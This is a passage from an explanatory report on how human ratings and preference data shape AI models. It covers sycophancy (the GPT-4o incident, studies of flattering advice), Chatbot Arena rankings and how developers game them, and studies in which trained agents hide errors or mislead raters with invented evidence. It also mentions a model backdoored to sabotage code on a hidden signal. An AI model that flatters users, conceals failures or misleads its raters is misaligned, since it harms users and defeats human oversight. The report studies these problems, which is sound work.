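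A small change in weights can have this effect even if the signals stay the same. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off an answer for unearned praise, and user ratings add 2 points. If the primary signal has a weight of 80 per cent and user ratings 20 per cent, praise changes the total reward by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. If the weights shift to 60 and 40 per cent, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights or say what the primary signal measured.

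Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new model.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

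The expert testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their vague doubts and the favourable user trial, and launched the model. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on the new training signal. OpenAI measures such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, and the more flattering model will score better in the trial. OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on users' immediate approval, and the expert testers came closest to providing one.

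The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback thus helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. People may have enjoyed individual answers but disliked the flattery after a weekend of it, or the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave high ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the first explanation. In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

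OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. It planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some users try certain models early, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but has not been publicly tested. The company called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. It still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

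### Advice that takes the user's side

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much users' rating of an answer depends on whether the answer agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular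 human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The human comparison figure is zero only because the researchers chose posts whose verdicts sounded unanimous, though individual readers would sometimes have sided with the poster. But the models also endorsed the user's action in 47 per cent of their clear replies to statements about deception, illegal acts and other harmful behaviour, so the result does not depend on the forum's standards alone.

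Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two models in a live chat. One model endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other did not.

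The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
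| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the adviser that agreed with them, and were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour afterwards. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those with the sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. The researchers measured intentions and letters, so they do not know how participants later behaved.

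The difference in rated quality is modest but easily large enough to decide a user trial. In the live chat, the sycophantic model's ratings were 0.46 points higher, which is about a third of a standard deviation, judging from the confidence interval. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic model would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other model about 59 times out of 100. If 100 people rated each model, the sycophantic one would have the higher average about 99 times out of 100.

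Changing the reply's style or apparent author did not protect people's judgement. In the first experiment, a warm, human-like style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so the endorsement itself influenced them. In the second, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. Those who thought an AI system had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their view of the dispute about as much. Many participants also described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

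The comparison has no neutral reply because participants in earlier tests often took neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings could therefore mean that people like endorsement, dislike criticism, or both. The distinction hardly matters for training, since either preference would reward a model for agreeing.

Agreement may not always have been a mistake in the live chat. Nobody had independently judged the participants' real conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. Those participants would have had no need to apologize, and an adviser who told them they were right would have deserved a higher rating. The imagined disputes are easier to assess because a crowd had already judged them, but people may respond differently when they are playing a role.

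### Deserved and undeserved agreement

To tell sycophancy from deserved agreement, a researcher needs to know whether the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Meta, tried to separate the two in three large sets of human preferences. They had a language model classify each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgement of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority human judgement 92 per cent of the time.

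Raters had different roles in the three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose answers as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

For each dataset, the researchers took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, for example, the shares were 35.5 per cent and 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points.

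| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple theory that raters generally prefer flattery.

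But the figures for invalid moral and personal claims fit the comparison with lenient grading. Members of the public asking about their own affairs had by far the largest preference for agreement when they were wrong. Crowd workers who played the user had only a small preference for it, and the annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred to see such claims challenged. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favor of agreement also rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when much did, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The increase in Chatbot Arena counts against the hope that users will value criticism most when they most need it.

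Asking about oneself may not have caused the difference, because the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. Some of the groups may be small, since the researchers included any with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval around a margin would extend roughly 14 points in each direction.

If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn to reward agreement in general, including when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking preference data for this imbalance and giving more weight to cases that call for a correction.

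### Whether RLHF causes sycophancy

A weak preference in the data can have a large effect on a trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Training therefore increases agreement with false beliefs if agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. When β is small, this happens if agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

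In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have the same reward, which exceeds that of all correcting answers by Δ. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βΔ)

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Model that first agreed 30% of the time | Model that first agreed 1% of the time |
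|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 59% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 83% | 10% |

A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with changes much less, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. If raters value the truth of a correction as much as agreement, Δ is zero and training changes nothing. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this predicted how the models' behaviour changed. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

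Shapira and colleagues explain how RLHF can amplify sycophancy, but the behaviour may begin before RLHF. They note that it also tends to increase with model size. In an early study of sycophancy, Perez and colleagues (2022) found no clear trend with the amount of RLHF. Among the largest models, the one without RLHF was one of the least sycophantic, but models with 22 billion parameters became, if anything, less sycophantic with more RLHF. Pre-training could explain the effect of size, because people who express an opinion online often get replies from others who share it, and larger models are better at predicting such replies.

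Sharma and colleagues' results from the training of Claude 2 support both sides. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages must have contributed. During reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The effect of a reward model therefore depends on the starting model and the method of optimisation. Still, this reward model did not remove sycophancy during training, as one that strongly penalised it should have.

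Some researchers think better instructions would solve much of the problem. A developer could show annotators examples of sycophantic answers, tell them to reject such answers, and include many prompts that tempt a model to agree. Most people can see when an assistant has changed its political opinion to suit the user, or praised a poor poem because the user wrote it. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy, which suggests that a reward can work against it. Instructions help less when annotators cannot tell that the user is wrong, as with the harder misconceptions, and they don't affect ratings from users. In experiments, training on simulated user feedback has produced manipulative behaviour.

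Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges that scored answers for qualities deliberately chosen as likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised these qualities than when they suppressed them. With randomly chosen qualities, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

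The same group found a larger effect that required no training. Placing a description of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore become more sycophantic even if its developer has removed any preference for flattery from the ratings.

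## Public votes between anonymous models

Votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena determine one of the most widely cited rankings of AI models. These visitors often preferred answers that agreed with them. LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley and other Californian universities, opened the website in April 2023. The project later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

### From votes to a ranking

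A visitor types any question and sees answers from two models, labelled only A and B. After one reply or a longer conversation, the visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so people cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024. Arena now reports more than 82 million votes.

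The operators turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving one score to each model instead of one to each answer. Two models can be compared without facing each other, through opponents they have in common. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Each score has an error band, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole band lies above its own. Several models can therefore share a rank, and a small change in score can move a model several places.

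Each vote has the same form as an annotator's comparison, so developers can also train reward models on it. The operators publish part of the data for anyone to use. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, developers who test an unreleased model on the site receive conversation data to help them improve it. Arena also uses more than five million votes in Max, a service that chooses a model for each request.

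### How often voters agree with experts

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom they call experts, judged the answers again without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Voters and experts agreed 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the two experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the quality of the votes was decent. They attributed most of the gap between the two agreement rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This fits what Hosking and colleagues found with crowd workers.

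These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. If two judges choose it with probabilities p₁ and p₂ but otherwise decide independently, they agree with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81.2 per cent of the time, and one expert preferred it 89.4 per cent of the time. If the voters and the expert had each chosen at random at these rates, they would still have agreed in about 75 per cent of battles. The table compares the reported agreement with this baseline, which is approximate because it ignores ties.

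| Judges | Llama 2 13B, reported | Llama 2 13B, baseline | GPT-3.5 Turbo, reported | GPT-3.5 Turbo, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Voters' average agreement with experts was only about 5 or 6 percentage points above the baseline. The votes still put the right model first in both match-ups, but by a smaller margin than the experts' judgements did. The test therefore supports the ranking where models differ greatly, but provides little evidence about models of similar quality.

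Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran another check that included more evenly matched models. Three experts judged 100 battles between models that can search the web. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voter 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A disagreement is not necessarily the voter's error, because only the voter, who asked the question, knows exactly what they wanted.

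Chiang and colleagues also expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A model that these voters prefer could still work poorly in a hospital or a law firm.

### Correcting the scores for length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of ChatBotArena, above models that many people considered more capable. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in battles between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini wrote in lists with many line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests.

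LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for such differences in style. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are the differences between their answers in length, lists, headers and bold text, and each γ is the weight given to one of those differences. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, (A − B)/(A + B), so that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. It then rescales the results to make the weights comparable. LMSYS estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

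| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with formatting only | Weight with length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length matters most by far. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation of the length measure, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.249, or about 1.28. It would win about 56 of 100 votes, as if its model led by 43 rating points. An answer that was one standard deviation higher on the list measure would win fewer than 51. Lists seem more important when the statistical model leaves out length, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

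The correction changed some ranks considerably. LMSYS also applied it to a separate ranking based on harder questions.

| Model | Rank on all questions | Rank on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

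However, the correction can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose model A explains each step of a calculation and model B gives only the result. Voters prefer A's longer answers because the explanations help. Because longer answers win more often, the regression attributes A's advantage to length and lowers its estimated strength. The votes and the correction would look the same if A had padded its answers with repetition and voters had been impressed by the length, but then the correction would be right. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, using step-by-step reasoning as its example, and said it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two cases.

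The correction can also leave biases in place because it adjusts only for features that someone thought to count, which leaves out confident wording, for example. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added adjustments for the number of emoji and how positive an answer sounds. The Arena version of the article again warns that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

### What more votes can and cannot fix

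Suppose two equally good models are compared repeatedly, and one always has the length advantage worth 43 points. If the uncorrected ranking measures quality, it should show no lead for either model.

| Votes between the two models | Expected lead | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 points | 21 to 65 |
| 10,000 | 43 points | 36 to 50 |
| 100,000 | 43 points | 41 to 45 |

The error band describes how much the score would change if similar people voted again. It shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a hundred times as many votes make it ten times narrower. But it still narrows around a lead of 43, because the new voters share the preference that produced that lead. With 82 million votes, chance is a minor problem for most comparisons, much smaller than the problem of shared preferences.

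### Developers who aim at the votes

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in the rankings. Users were confused because they found it no better than some models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which users did not have. The votes may have correctly measured that version's appeal, but they did not measure the quality of the public version.

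Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers could see the results privately and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

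A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several model variants may just be keeping the luckiest one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error bands overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who could discard the lower score would still have gained the four places.

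The gain from luck alone is fairly small. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a score due to chance is about 6 points, and the highest of 50 random draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points. New votes after the release remove the gain, because the variant is unlikely to be so lucky again.

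Voters may also like some variants more than others, and fresh votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the best one. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that were good at different things, and these scored 1059 and 1097. Their simulations produced larger gains, but they report these inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

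LMArena also argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help developers find their best one. This defence is fair to the extent that votes measure quality. If voters also reward length or flattery, choosing the top-rated variant favours those traits too, just as keeping the highest-rated of 16 answers raises appeal along with quality.

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data brings a similar advantage. They fine-tuned a Cohere model with seven billion parameters on three mixtures of data, then compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. They also tested the Cohere model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

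| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering the kind of questions used in Arena without gaining general knowledge. LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have preferred the trained models. A flat MMLU score also does not prove that the gain was superficial, because a model can learn to explain things better without learning new facts.

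The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups and believed only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It has since decided to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This addresses lucky scores, but developers may still test several variants, and LMArena has not adopted the proposal that developers publish every score.

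### Citations that do not support the claim

A link to a source lets voters check an answer, but it can also impress people who never open it. Miroyan and colleagues studied this in a part of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. They collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. As LMSYS had done, they added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model.

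Answers that cited more sources did better, with a weight of 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. For example, if an answer gives a museum's opening time as nine, a page that lists the same time supports the claim, a page about the museum's paintings is irrelevant, and a page that lists ten o'clock contradicts it.

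| Relation of the cited page to the claim | Weight in voters' choices |
|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.29 |
| Is irrelevant to it | 0.27 |
| Contradicts it | Not distinguishable from zero |

Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence people. But this is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in ways the analysis did not measure. The automatic checker could also have labelled some useful background pages as irrelevant.

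Another result from the same project reflects better on voters. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Voters had no clear preference overall, but they preferred the version with search on factual questions. They could apparently recognise more precise or current answers without seeing any links.

Experts respond to citations somewhat differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions, and 169 choices by annotators who had or were working towards doctorates. Both groups could look up the sources. They measured the number of citations and their diversity, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Eight citations have a diversity of 0 if they all go to one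 paper, and 2 if they are split evenly among four.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Chance of being chosen, larger dataset | Chance of being chosen, smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that do not match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

The experts' dislike of additional citations and the Search Arena result are both compatible with a preference for varied sources. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, which is closer to what Hou and colleagues call diversity. When diversity is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already used.

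The penalty for mismatched references shows that experts noticed some errors, but a reader can find these without opening the cited papers. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts can make "lazy or heuristic assessments of citation quality". This warning is plausible but not a finding, because they did not measure how carefully the experts read or whether the cited papers supported the claims. They recommend explicit criteria for citations and tools that show annotators the relevant passage.

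### The ranking in late 2026

Arena still bases its main rankings on blind votes, and these rankings now also cover images, video and web development. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, only models that are generally available to the global public can appear. A style-controlled version of the text ranking still exists. A maintainer updated the published data after a user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing.

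Arena has also started to rank models without a new human vote on each answer. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its AutoEvals have, since July 2026, used reward models trained on millions of past votes. This is faster than waiting for voters, but it adds the reward models' errors to those of the voters.

For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, Arena has added measures that depend less on what users like. One is how often a model's commands fail. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that redefining this measure shifted many models' positions. In October 2026, Arena introduced an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion of tasks.

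## Training on ratings when raters cannot check the answer

Raters often see only a log or a final report of an agent's work, so the agent can make a failure look like a success. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that when raters see only part of what happened, training rewards whatever looks best to them, which may not be the best behaviour.

### What a rater infers from a log

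Lang and colleagues kept the generous assumptions of earlier theory. The rater has stable preferences and chooses between two pieces of work according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer can collect unlimited comparisons. They changed only one thing, which is that the rater has to infer what happened from incomplete evidence:

apparent value = Σ (rater's belief that s happened) × (true value of s)

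The sum covers every course of events s that the rater considers possible after seeing the evidence. Training on the ratings then favours the strategy with the highest average apparent value.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets other programs compute on the graphics card. The user gains 1 point from the driver and 10 from CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose the user loses another 5 points when the agent hides a failure, and the CUDA installation works one time in five.

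If only the driver appears in the log, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. Suppose a trusting rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20 per cent and a suspicious rater puts it at 80 per cent.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value to trusting rater | Apparent value to suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −1.0 | −7.0 |
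| Tries CUDA and logs any error | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | −5.0 | 1.4 | −3.4 |

The best choice is to stop after the driver, but training with the trusting rater favours hiding errors, the worst choice for the user. When the installation works, the rater sees a success, and when it fails, the rater assumes the agent probably never tried. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the agent's work looks better than it is. Their definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

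The suspicious rater judges stopping very harshly because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training therefore favours trying to install CUDA and logging any error, although the attempt usually fails and the user would be better off if the agent stopped. This is overjustification, in which the agent does something worse for the user to keep the rater from underestimating its performance.

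Both raters end up with the wrong beliefs about their agent, because the trusting rater's agent hides every error and the suspicious rater's agent hides none. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of Lang's co-authors, Filan points out that this is hard to avoid, since a rater would need a belief that leads training to produce an agent matching it. Emmons agrees with Filan that overjustification is a loss that comes with being cautious, and doesn't consider it a new danger. He notes that the same incentive also leads an agent to tell people about good work they would otherwise miss.

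The two failures follow from a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If training replaces the best strategy with one that only looks better, the apparent value rises and the true value falls, so the apparent value minus the true value increases. The rater must then overestimate the agent more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that at least one of the two failures must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same evidence.

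The researchers also tested a remedy with simulated raters, in which the training method accounted for what the rater could see and would believe. In four cases where ordinary training produced the wrong strategy, the adjusted method produced the right one three times, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. But in the installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide an error, so no number of ratings can show whether the user cares about the difference. The remedy also requires the developer to know what raters believe, which is unrealistic for complex tasks.

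The theory concerns evidence that raters cannot see, but a rater who has all the evidence but too little time to examine it is in a similar position. If every answer is either right or wrong and the rater accepts or rejects each one, an overestimate is a wrong answer that the rater accepts, or a false positive. Researchers can count false positives when they already know the right answers.

### Two tasks with known answers

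*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) compared models before and after training, using two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

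The researchers started with two small models of about seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained both to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they ran the reinforcement learning twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general-purpose one trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena.

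The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated human ratings by rewarding the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The group hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and gave them three minutes per question. It hired ten students with Python experience to judge the programming answers. They had ten minutes per question and could run the program on their own tests. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts, so they had a stronger reason to look for errors than most annotators do.

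Even so, the readers could not check everything. The average passage had about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read once at 240 words a minute.

| Outcome | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
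| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of more answers after training, although correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts became less accurate than chance. They also approved a larger share of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues calculated that share only from questions the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise.

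The table makes it unlikely that raters simply became more lenient towards all answers. Approving a wrong answer adds a wrong verdict, while approving a right one avoids a wrong verdict. If correctness stayed the same, the extra approvals of wrong answers therefore equal half the sum of the changes in approval and wrong verdicts, and the extra approvals of right answers equal half the difference. For programming, these come to about 14.4 and −0.1 points, so nearly all the additional approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the task-specific reward, they are 10.8 and −4.8 points, so raters also approved fewer right answers.

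Raters tried at least as hard when they judged the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The error rate rose for 71 per cent of readers with the task-specific reward, for 76 per cent of readers with the general reward, and for 90 per cent of programmers. The result for programmers is barely statistically significant because there were only ten of them.

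In general, the trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and included more convincing evidence, some of it invented. After training, wrong programs more often passed the raters' own tests and were harder to read. Part of the programming result could reflect real improvement, because a program that passes 33 of 34 tests is counted as wrong, just like one that passes none. In one published pair of wrong programs, the share of tests passed fell from 58.3 per cent before training to 26.8 per cent after it, while in another pair it rose from zero to 26.8 per cent.

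The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only for correct answers. On a sample of 160 questions per task, correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward mattered more than reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector that reads a model's internal activity could find the errors. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own trained model, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage its work when given a hidden signal. A model that sabotages a program may internally represent the difference between good and bad work, while a model that cannot solve the problem may not.

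### How much a larger panel would help

The programming data also allow an estimate of how well ratings could track correctness if random disagreement disappeared. Individual verdicts correlated at .49 with correctness, and two people's verdicts on the same program correlated at .63. By the attenuation formula, the corrected correlation is

.49 / √(.63 × 1) = .62

A very large panel would therefore do better than one rater, but its average verdict would still account for only about 38 per cent of the variation in correctness.

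This estimate treats the agreement between two raters as the reliability of one rating, and assumes that the full set of tests identifies correct programs without error. If some faulty programs pass the tests, the true correlation could be higher. Part of the shortfall may also come from raters being too generous or too strict overall, because two yes-or-no measures can correlate perfectly only if they have the same share of yes answers.

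Individual verdicts correlated at .59 with the two easy tests that served as the reward, so the same calculation gives a correlation of .74 for the large panel's verdicts. The easy tests therefore predicted people's opinions better than correctness did, probably because the raters relied on simple tests too.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a serious objection to the reading experiments. They had planned to build on the study, but when they repeated the training, their model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The original starting model already chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions. This led them to examine the code.

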